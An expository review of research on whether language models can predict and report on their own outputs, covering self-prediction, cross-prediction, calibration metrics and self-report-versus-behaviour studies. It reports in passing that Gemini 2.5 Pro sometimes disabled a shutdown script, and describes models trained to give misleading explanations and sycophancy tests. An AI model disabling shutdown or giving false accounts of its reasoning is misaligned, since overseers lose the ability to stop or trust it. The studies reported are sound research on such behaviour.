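# Asking a Language Model What It Will Say: Self-Report as a Measurement Baseline

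## What a model's report about itself is, and why researchers use it as a baseline

In research on language models, a self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself that addresses it as "you", such as "What would your answer be?" or "Do you think this is a test?" The question concerns either what the model will write or what is happening inside it at that moment. Asking takes one extra prompt and no special equipment, so researchers who build more elaborate instruments, especially ones that read a model's internal computations, use the question as a baseline, a simple method that their instruments have to beat.

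*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) describes a test in which a model answers questions about a story before writing it. Bai's group had several small open models write stories, and had another model, GPT 5.4 mini, write questions about each finished story, such as how long it is, what its characters are called, and whether the lighthouse is old. For the instruction "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", the keeper was a man named Eli. A model that answered "Eli" before writing that story would have predicted itself correctly. Whether it would also have shown any knowledge of itself is a harder question, and depends on how such a model works.

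### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A selection rule picks one, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. So when the model is asked for the keeper's name, it hasn't yet written any of the story, even in draft.

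The model turns text into probabilities by passing every token through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) indexes activations by layer and token, so each one is the state of one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the small Meta model studied in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), each list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers, so a ten-token instruction produces about 1.3 million numbers. These numbers contain whatever the model has computed about the text, but people can't interpret them by looking at them. Researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to pick out one piece of information, or activation readers, which are language models trained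 to describe another model's activations in words.

The rule for selecting tokens affects how well a model can predict its own output. Greedy generation always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt leads to the same story. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the model is about to name a character and gives "Eli" a probability of 40 per cent and three other names 30, 20 and 10. At a temperature of 0.5, "Eli" rises to 53 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 33. Even a prediction based on the model's exact probabilities would often be wrong about a single sampled story. Bai used greedy generation as the reference for this kind of reason, since it gives one definite story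 to check the model's answer against.

### Future outputs and present states

Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a model's descriptions of its behaviour (the tokens it produces and the patterns in them) from its descriptions of its mechanisms (its internal features, circuits and parameters). The two need different checks. An experimenter can check a claim about a future output by running the model on the instruction in a separate conversation and comparing the output with the claim.

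A claim about a present internal state cannot be checked so directly. If a model reports that it takes the user to be a woman, or the conversation to be a test, the experimenter has to infer from other evidence what the activations represent. Huang and colleagues used a data set whose makers asked the subject model (the model under study) several questions about each user and kept only the dialogues in which all its answers fitted the same assumption. The labels therefore use consistent behaviour as a proxy for the internal state, and Huang and colleagues describe them as noisy.

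Word probabilities are a partial exception, because anyone who runs an open model can measure them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave each sentence. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance, but they agreed with each other only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

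A question about the keeper's name can be about the model's future output or its present plan. Under greedy generation, the instruction determines which name the model will write, but the activations may not represent "Eli" when the question is asked. The model may choose the name only when it reaches that point in the sentence, in which case it has no plan to report yet, even though its future output can still be predicted.

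### Four ways to be right

Suppose the model's answer is "Eli" and the keeper in its story is named Eli. One possibility is that, while answering, the model internally ran part of the computation that would have produced the story and reported the result. Researchers call this self-simulation.

The model may instead have inferred the answer from the prompt. Any reader could get the name from an instruction that mentioned "old Eli and his lamp", though the clues are often much fainter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that the experimenters had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the models or better, even though the task seems to require access to the activations. When Singh and colleagues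 used labels that no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy dropped almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a model has no direct access to its temperature setting. They show one inferring it, sometimes correctly, from the style of its own text, and they count this as minimal introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, disagree. They compare it to a patient announcing a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else has used. They had four models write a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence and then judge their own temperature. The models nearly always answered "low" after the factual sentence and "high" after the crazy one, and they judged their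 own temperature no better than they judged one another's.

A third possibility is that the model has learned how AI assistants usually behave. If machine-written stories favour certain names for lonely old men, a model trained on enough of them can guess a typical name and be right about itself because it behaves typically. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with their own measured behaviour about as well as their predictions about themselves did (0.28 and 0.24).

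A model may also repeat what training taught it about itself. Sometimes this is obvious, as when a model names the company that made it, but it can be harder to spot. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions so that its replies would contain an arbitrary label as their first or second word. Afterwards the model could answer "What will my first word likely be?", even though the fine-tuning had not included that question. The paper attributes this to association, meaning that the label the model had learned to link with a prompt also comes up when it is asked about that prompt. The model would seem to have inside knowledge to an observer who saw only the prompt, since no one could guess an arbitrary label from it, but an observer with the training set could look the label up.

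Only the internal working-out requires privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces the term with the example of hunger, which a person feels but everyone else has to infer. A language model has privileged access if it can learn something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not learn as well. Inference from the prompt doesn't meet this condition, because the observer can read the prompt too. Neither does general knowledge of assistants, nor recital if the observer has the same training text. Some researchers add further conditions, such as a limit on how much computation the observer may use, or require more than privileged access before they call something introspection.

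The worry that a self-report can be fluent and plausible but have no basis in the process it describes predates language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments on people's explanations of their own behaviour and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, or aware of the stimulus but not of its influence. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that subjects based their explanations on existing theories about what plausibly causes what. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is also conspicuous and plausible, so an accurate report does not prove access. Not all psychologists accepted this view. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their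 opponents Ericsson and Simon as typical of a field with polarised views on introspection.

Language models produce reports of this kind partly because their training text is full of people describing their own minds. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it, the account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. A human poet might well have done so, and the model learned from self-descriptions written by human poets.

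### The question as a baseline

Researchers still use self-reports as a baseline, mainly because they are easy to collect. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, and often a good deal of training and computing as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends trying the methods that take the least effort first, starting with prompting, and reports a case where nothing else was necessary. While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute precedence, the model always complied.

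An activation reader that reports "the model is unsure about modular arithmetic" has achieved little if the words "modular arithmetic" appear in the text just before. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* points out that a method that simply reads the text would do as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an activation reader of the original 2025 design, which the paper aims to improve, with a baseline in which Qwen3-8B itself answers the same question with the whole text in view. Both were asked why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The reader scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last token's activation, and 2.10, which beat the baseline, when it had the last fifty.

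Researchers draw two inferences from comparisons of this sort. Both are reasonable first guesses, but either can be wrong. One is that the model cannot report what the tool finds, so the tool adds something. Huang and colleagues reason this way when they present their activation reader as revealing information "that models fail to self-report", such as the use of a secret hint. The other is that the model can report the same information, so no tool is necessary.

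In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give a confident explanation that cited the wrong facts. An outside predictor saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the rest. It could also be given either the copy's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The experimenters elicited the explanation by starting the copy's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", which is similar to asking a second-person question but not the same.

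Zhong and colleagues also put a ceiling on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Write A for the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision over and above everything else the predictor has. If the explanation already contains all that the tool would show, the right-hand side is zero and so is the gain. A study that never asked for the explanation could credit the tool with information that was available for the price of a prompt. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

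When the copies had learned truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as every tool, as the second inference predicts. When they had learned no explanations, the tools should have helped, according to the first inference, but only some did. Methods that trace how strongly each input fact affects the decision helped by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate concepts, gave no reliable benefit. So when a model doesn't explain its decisions, a tool has room to add information, but any given tool may still add nothing.

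A model's self-report can also be uninformative because of how the question is asked. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would misbehave in a given situation, the answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates. When they asked the same models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. A researcher who had tried only the first question would have set the baseline too low, which would have made any tool compared with it look better.

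The copies with misleading explanations show why it is difficult to do without tools. They gave reasons as readily as the truthful copies and in the same form, "yes, because" followed by a short list of facts, but those facts had not affected the decision. A reader can't tell the two groups apart from the wording of a single explanation. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because they had planted the rules themselves.

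## How the question is put and the answer scored

When researchers can't plant a rule in a model, they can still check what it predicts about its own output. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for testing these predictions, and later studies have built on it.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses a prompt that different models answer differently. Binder and colleagues used short tasks, such as naming the next animal after "sheep, lion, cow" or finishing a sentence from Wikipedia. If every model gave the same answer, a correct prediction would show only that the model could do the task. For example, many models could say that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 without knowing anything about themselves. To meet this requirement, *Me, Myself, and π* generated 750 ethical dilemmas, had three models judge each one, and kept the 196 on which the judges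 disagreed most.

To record the actual behaviour, the experimenter then gives the model the prompt in a separate conversation that contains nothing else, usually at temperature 0 (greedy generation). In a shared conversation, the model could copy its earlier answer when making the prediction, or write an answer to match a prediction it had already made.

In a new conversation, the experimenter then asks about a property of the output. A typical question begins "Suppose you were asked the following", repeats the prompt, and ends "What is the second character of your output?" Other questions ask whether the answer starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Binder and colleagues avoided asking for the output itself because a model could get that right by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. A model that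 says "horse" after "sheep, lion, cow" may just have continued the list. To answer "o", it has to work out "horse" and then the second letter without writing the word down.

Asking for a letter of the output adds a difficulty unrelated to self-knowledge. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, so a model could correctly anticipate "horse" and still get the letter wrong. A low score on one property is therefore weak evidence that the model can't anticipate its output. Binder and colleagues tested several properties.

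The model also has to answer without written reasoning, often called chain-of-thought. Otherwise it could write "horse" and then report the "o", which would test only its spelling. *Me, Myself, and π* bans written reasoning for this reason. Binder and colleagues also expected that basic introspection would not depend on it. The ban matters less when the model is asked how often it would do something across many situations, because drafting one reply doesn't reveal a rate. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates and ran their largest models both with and without reasoning.

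Finally, the experimenter extracts the same property from the recorded output and compares it with the prediction. The experimenter also needs a rule for refusals. Binder and colleagues dropped a prompt if the model had refused it or answered in the wrong form, but they counted a refused prediction as wrong, so that a model could not raise its score by choosing which predictions to make. Models that had no training in self-prediction refused about half of the prediction questions, so they could not score much above 50 per cent even if all their other predictions were correct.

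### Accuracy and its floor

For N prompts, let gᵢ be the property of the actual output on prompt i and ĝᵢ the model's prediction. Then

accuracy = (number of prompts where ĝᵢ = gᵢ) / N

floor = (number of prompts where gᵢ takes its most common value) / N.

The floor is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, whatever the prompt. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80 per cent. A self-prediction accuracy of 75 per cent would then be a failure, but it would be impressive for a property whose most common value appeared only 20 per cent of the time. Beating the floor shows that the predictions depend on the prompt in some useful way, but it does not show that the model has privileged access.

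### Predicted probabilities

Accuracy at temperature 0 doesn't measure how close the model came to giving a different answer. Binder and colleagues therefore sampled 20 actual answers and 20 predictions at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 prompts. They then measured calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match the actual ones.

In their example, a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second letter of both "cat" and "bat" is "a", so the correct prediction is "a" with a probability of 70 per cent and "e" with 30 per cent. Suppose the model is asked to predict the second letter and writes "a" and "e" equally often. Its prediction is 20 percentage points too low for "a" and 20 too high for "e", so its mean absolute deviation is 20 points.

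With many prompts, Binder and colleagues sort the actual probabilities into B bins and compare averages:

MAD = (1/B) · Σ |p̄_b − q̄_b|,

where p̄_b is the average actual probability in bin b and q̄_b is the average predicted probability for the same properties. Lower is better. Averaging within bins can hide errors, though. If "a" had an actual probability of 70 per cent on two prompts and the model predicted 50 on one and 90 on the other, the average prediction would be 70 and the deviation zero.

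*Me, Myself, and π* uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For actual probabilities p and predicted probabilities q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the actual distribution, and it grows quickly when the prediction gives a low probability to a frequent answer. In the animal example, the 50/50 prediction has a divergence of 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. A 90/10 prediction is also off by 20 percentage points on each letter, but its divergence is about 0.15, because it gives only 10 per cent to an answer that comes up 30 per cent of the time. A 100/0 prediction would have an infinite divergence.

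The paper applies this to dilemmas with two possible actions. The target p is the pair of probabilities that the model gives after reasoning in writing, averaged over ten runs. The self-prediction p′ is the model's forecast of those probabilities, made without reasoning. The control, p\*, is the model's immediate answer to the dilemma when the prompt doesn't mention its future self. If KL(p‖p′) is smaller than KL(p‖p\*), the self-prediction is closer to the model's considered answer than its immediate answer is. The target is itself a stated probability, which the model writes as "P(A)" and a number at the end of its reasoning, rather than a count of how often it chooses A.

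### Predicted rates

Some behaviours only make sense as rates, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions of such rates in three ways. For C situations with measured rates yᵢ and predicted rates ŷᵢ, they calculated

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² · Σ(yᵢ − mean y)²]

bias = (1/C) · Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

mean absolute error = (1/C) · Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|.

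The Pearson correlation r shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. Bias shows whether they are too high or too low overall.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10, 20, 30 and 60 per cent of runs in four situations. The table scores three sets of predictions.

| Predicted rates (%) | r | Bias (points) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | −30 | 30 |
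| 20, 20, 40, 50 | 0.93 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1.00 | −27 | 27 |

If a model always answers 0, its answers give no information about which situation is worse. Because its predictions don't vary, the formula for r divides by zero, and Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as a correlation of 0. For the second row, r is 900 / √(675 · 1,400), or about 900 / 972, which gives 0.93. The third row has a perfect correlation even though every prediction is a tenth of the true rate. A developer could use those predictions to decide which situations to test first, but would be badly misled if they used them to decide whether the model was safe to release.

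The measured rates are uncertain too. With 20 runs per situation, a true rate of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a predictor that knew the true rates would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the best achievable correlation, the noise ceiling, by simulation. They treat the measured rates as true, simulate measuring them again twice, and correlate the two sets of results. The average correlation over 300 such pairs is called the reliability, and

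noise ceiling = √reliability.

The square root is needed because both simulated sets contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction would contain none. For the four situations above, the ceiling is roughly 0.9 with 20 runs each and roughly 0.75 with five. Blandfort and Pawar discard cases where reliability is below 0.5 or the model's behaviour never varies. A correlation near zero in those cases would be weak evidence about the model's self-knowledge, because there was hardly anything measurable to predict.

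### Rates, choices and tenses

Blandfort and Pawar's rate question asks in how many of 100 situations "would you" take the action, and the models they tested often answered exactly 0. In a test of different wordings, 72 per cent of individual answers were zeros. Such an answer may be closer to a statement of policy ("I would not do that") than to an estimate. The forced choice between two situations doesn't allow a flat denial, which may be part of why it tracked behaviour better. But it produces only a ranking, so it can't be scored for bias or absolute error, and it can't distinguish a model that misbehaves in 6 per cent of runs from one that does so in 60 per cent. Models can also favour whichever option comes first, so Blandfort and Pawar swapped the order in half the runs.

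The way the question describes the behaviour also affects the prediction. In one test, models could earn more points on an exam by picking an answer they believed was wrong. When the question spelled this out, a small Gemini model's average predicted rate of doing so fell from 75 per cent to 0. In a different test, Llama 4 Maverick answered 0 every time until the question was reworded in slang, with a remark that models do this sort of thing all the time. Its predictions then correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same wording didn't work on the other models, so a prompt tuned on one model may not give a fair baseline for another.

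The tense of the question also varies between studies. Binder and colleagues used both the hypothetical "Suppose you were asked" and the retrospective "Previously, you were asked", followed by a question about "the response you gave". *Me, Myself, and π* uses the future tense and asks for a particular word "you will output". At temperature 0, all three wordings have the same correct answer, because the prompt determines the output. But the retrospective version refers to a response that doesn't appear in the conversation, so a model could reasonably answer that it never gave one. Binder and colleagues' rule would count that answer as a wrong prediction.

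### The same conversation or a new one

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested what happens when the self-report and the behaviour occur in the same conversation. They gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioural tasks. In the risk-taking task, a model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The last task measured implicit bias through word associations in six areas of stereotyping.

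One questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. Its items were specific to the task, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully".

Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questionnaire, then correlated the model's self-reports with its behaviour across those runs. These correlations show whether one model's behaviour shifts when its self-report does. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations show whether a model correctly identifies which situations are worse, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

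When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the task-specific questions had an average correlation of +0.25 with behaviour. Without the implicit-bias task, where Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch, the average was +0.40. That is within the range for people, whose intentions typically correlate with their actions at 0.25 to 0.50. The Big Five questionnaire's correlations were no higher than about +0.07 on any of the other three tasks, and none was distinguishable from zero. For each task, this comparison used the scale from each questionnaire that had the strongest correlation, which inflates the results for both questionnaires.

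*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests whether models' self-reports fail to match their behaviour because the questions are about broad human traits. Its 300 new items instead describe things models actually do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested detail. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their self-reports still mostly failed to match their behaviour, with verbosity the only exception, so the use of human traits can't be the whole explanation.

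Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations, keeping the other settings the same. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
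| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared. The self-reports stayed fairly similar (+0.59), but the behaviour changed once the model could no longer see the questionnaire. The earlier correlation therefore seems to have arisen because the questionnaire influenced what the model did next. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation could conclude that the self-report was reliable, even though it would not predict how the model treats users in conversations without the questionnaire.

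The honesty result mostly held, which is better evidence that a stable tendency underlies both the report and the behaviour. The implicit bias result was also stable, but stronger stated intentions to categorise without bias went with more stereotyped responses. Those self-reports would mislead anyone who took them at face value, though someone who knew about the reversal could still learn from them.

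The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation was almost as high as Claude Haiku 4.5's in a shared conversation, but it fell from +0.72 there to −0.14 across separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models detailed personas, in case they lacked a stable character to report on. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but didn't restore the link with behaviour for any of the nine models that lacked it.

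## Predicting its own next words and answers

Language models are poor at predicting themselves without training. Binder and colleagues found this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. They then trained the models to predict themselves better and devised a test of whether the improvement came from knowledge that only the model could have. Later studies dispute what the results mean, but several still use a version of the test.

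### Before and after training

Before training, the models scored close to what they would get by always guessing the most common answer, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. Most models' predictions also fitted another model's outputs about as well as their own, so they were plausible guesses about what some model might write.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct answer from the model's recorded behaviour. The questions covered six kinds of task, such as completing a Wikipedia sentence, naming the next country in a sequence, or deciding whether a company should raise its prices. In the test, the models had to report the same properties of their output, such as its second letter, but for six new kinds of task, including animal sequences, story sentences and exam questions.

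GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after training. Part of that gain may not reflect self-knowledge, because untrained models refused about half of the questions and trained models answered nearly all of them. The gain was also uneven, and GPT-4o still scored no higher than the floor when asked for the third word of its output.

A more basic difficulty is that a trained model might be using only what it learned from the examples. Anyone who studied thirty thousand of them could learn a lot about how the model behaves, for instance that it usually picks the cautious option.

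### An outside predictor with the same examples

Binder and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to predict the first, a method they call cross-prediction. After training Llama to predict itself, they recorded the trained version's behavior, because fine-tuning slightly changes what a model writes. They then used these records to train GPT-4o to predict the trained Llama. Both models had the same number and mix of examples about Llama, so if the examples were all that mattered, Llama should have had no consistent advantage. The experimenters then swapped the models' roles.

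| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Testing both directions matters because one model might simply be better at the task. GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it scored almost 17 points lower than Llama at predicting Llama.

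GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and on the kinds of tasks used in training, stronger models predicted GPT-3.5 better than it predicted itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out an answer and a property of that answer in one step.

Binder and colleagues tested whether the outside predictor just needed more examples by varying the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent at about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2 per cent, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6 per cent accuracy.

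This makes a shortage of similar examples an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't fully meet Binder and colleagues' starting definition of introspection. That definition calls for an outside predictor with all of the target's training data, whereas theirs had a sample of the target's behaviour, which they assume is roughly equivalent. In their own study, Blandfort and Pawar use the measured behaviour of other models, which they consider a stronger control than an imitator trained on a finite sample.

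### Calibration and changed behaviour

Two further results are harder to explain by memorisation of the training examples. Those examples gave only the model's answer at temperature 0, not how likely its other answers were, but training still improved the models' predicted probabilities. For the second letter of an animal's name, Llama's mean absolute deviation fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The predictions also tracked the second and third most likely letters.

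These probabilities would be hard to learn from examples that never mention them, so the model probably drew on something it computes when it answers the prompt itself. But the effect was less general than the animal result suggests. GPT-4o was better calibrated than its outside predictor on several properties, but Llama had no clear advantage in predicting its ethical choices or which option it would pick from a set.

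In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved prediction. They then asked the model to predict its answers to other prompts where the fine-tuning had changed its answer. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If GPT-4o had been relying on stored facts about itself, its predictions should have continued to describe the old behaviour.

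Fine-tuning can also make a model more repetitive, and so easier to predict. Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts so that the most common answer was equally common before and after fine-tuning, and the result held. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 again gave weak ones. But when fine-tuned on more than about 1,000 of the new answers, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves at all.

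### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. In their example, a model is asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers compute its continuation, "Fuji", and later layers extract the second letter, so the model outputs "u". All of this happens while the model is producing one token, and "Fuji" never appears in the text.

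Self-simulation would explain why an outside predictor does badly. If GPT-4o worked out its own continuation, it might get "Everest", and it would then have to correct for every difference between itself and Llama. It would also explain the other two results. The calculation that produces "Fuji" also gives probabilities to other mountains, and when fine-tuning changes how the model completes sentences, the simulated completion changes too. But Binder and colleagues inferred the mechanism from behaviour and did not look for "Fuji" in a model's activations.

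Self-simulation should work best when the answer depends on the first few tokens of the output, and the observed failures are consistent with this. In earlier experiments, most models could not score above the floor when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, say whether their film review would be positive, or estimate the length of their response. One prompt asked for a 500-word detective story. To find the detective's name by simulation, a model might have to generate many tokens internally while writing only one.

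Sycophancy was a different kind of failure, because Llama's predictions about itself were useful but no better than another model's. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 per cent of the time, well above the floor of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. This may be because models tend to back down on difficult questions, which another model can also recognise.

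Sycophancy matters much more to a safety assessment than the second letter of a model's output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage for self-prediction on a related problem. It trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. The training made their predictions much better, but each model learned to predict the other just as well as the other predicted itself. Larger models could still have an advantage in predicting themselves.

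Training in self-prediction also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On a benchmark of situational awareness, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it. The one clear improvement, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on predicting its own tokens, which is almost the same as the training task.

In most of these cases it would be easier to run the model than to ask it what it would say, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to say what they would have decided if the prompt had been different. The researchers therefore let the models send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and read its answer, instead of predicting it.

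### Does resemblance explain the advantage?

One objection is that a model's advantage in predicting itself is trivial. Two calculators with the same rounding error agree with each other more often than with a calculator of another make, but their agreement isn't evidence of self-knowledge. On this view, fine-tuning merely taught the models to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked", so Llama answers "What is the second letter of the next word?" correctly about itself because it completes the sentence in its usual way.

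Binder and colleagues reply that if the hypothetical question were just a rephrasing, untrained models should have been good at it, and they were not. They add that the advantage isn't automatic, since it was tiny for GPT-3.5 and absent for sycophancy. A critic could answer that the untrained models failed because they misinterpreted the wording, and that training corrected this.

The critic's account and self-simulation are hard to tell apart. In both, the model works out its usual answer internally and then reports a property of it. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as introspection. It meets Binder and colleagues' definition, because the model is right about something in its own behavior that an outsider with the same examples gets wrong. Singh and colleagues add a second condition, which they call second-order computation, that the report must come from monitoring the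 process that produces the answer. Running that process again may not be enough.

Song, Mahowald and Hu compared models' grammar judgements with their word probabilities. They argue that models predict one another better the more alike they are, and that each model is most like itself. In their data, models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts part of this argument. It attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but concludes that the results don't demonstrate the model's explicit awareness of its own processing.

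The dispute matters less for a baseline than for a theory of introspection, because a model's reliable predictions of its own behavior are useful even if they come from resemblance. But resemblance gives no reason to trust the model's reports about anything other than its outputs. For example, if a model correctly predicts the "u" in "Fuji" by completing the sentence internally, its answer doesn't show how it chose Fuji.

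A second objection is that the cross-prediction test addressed GPT-4o as "you" even when the correct answer was what Llama would write. This could have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because the natural response was its own answer. Binder and colleagues did not expect the wording to prevent GPT-4o from learning to predict Llama over tens of thousands of examples, and they mention that early experiments supported them. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent, but this doesn't settle whether the wording mattered, because a persistent bias towards its own answers could also have kept accuracy down. A cleaner comparison would name the target model in the questions to both predictors.

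*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing explanations. A model explained its own behaviour, models from other families explained it too, and a third group of models used the explanations to predict what the first model would do. The model's own explanations improved these predictions more than the others did, even when the other explainers were stronger models. Some of the models had written out their reasoning before answering and may have drawn on it when explaining themselves, but the Gemma 3 models, which had not, still had an advantage.

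### Introspect-Bench

Binder and colleagues had to train their models before any advantage appeared. *Me, Myself, and π* tests newer models without such training, using Introspect-Bench, a benchmark with four tasks and 796 items.

In the first task, the model gets one of 200 creative-writing prompts and predicts the first, second or third word of its reply. Scores ranged from 38.2 per cent for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. These scores aren't comparable with the untrained GPT-4o's 32.6 per cent in 2024, although they are higher. Creative replies often open with a stock phrase such as "Once upon a time", so a model could do quite well by knowing how stories begin. The prompt also used "The", a common first word, as its example of the required format. Without the floor for each word position, it is hard to say how good 60 per cent is.

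In the second task, models predict what they will conclude about the ethical dilemmas after reasoning in writing. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate answers were. The paper takes this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term decisions.

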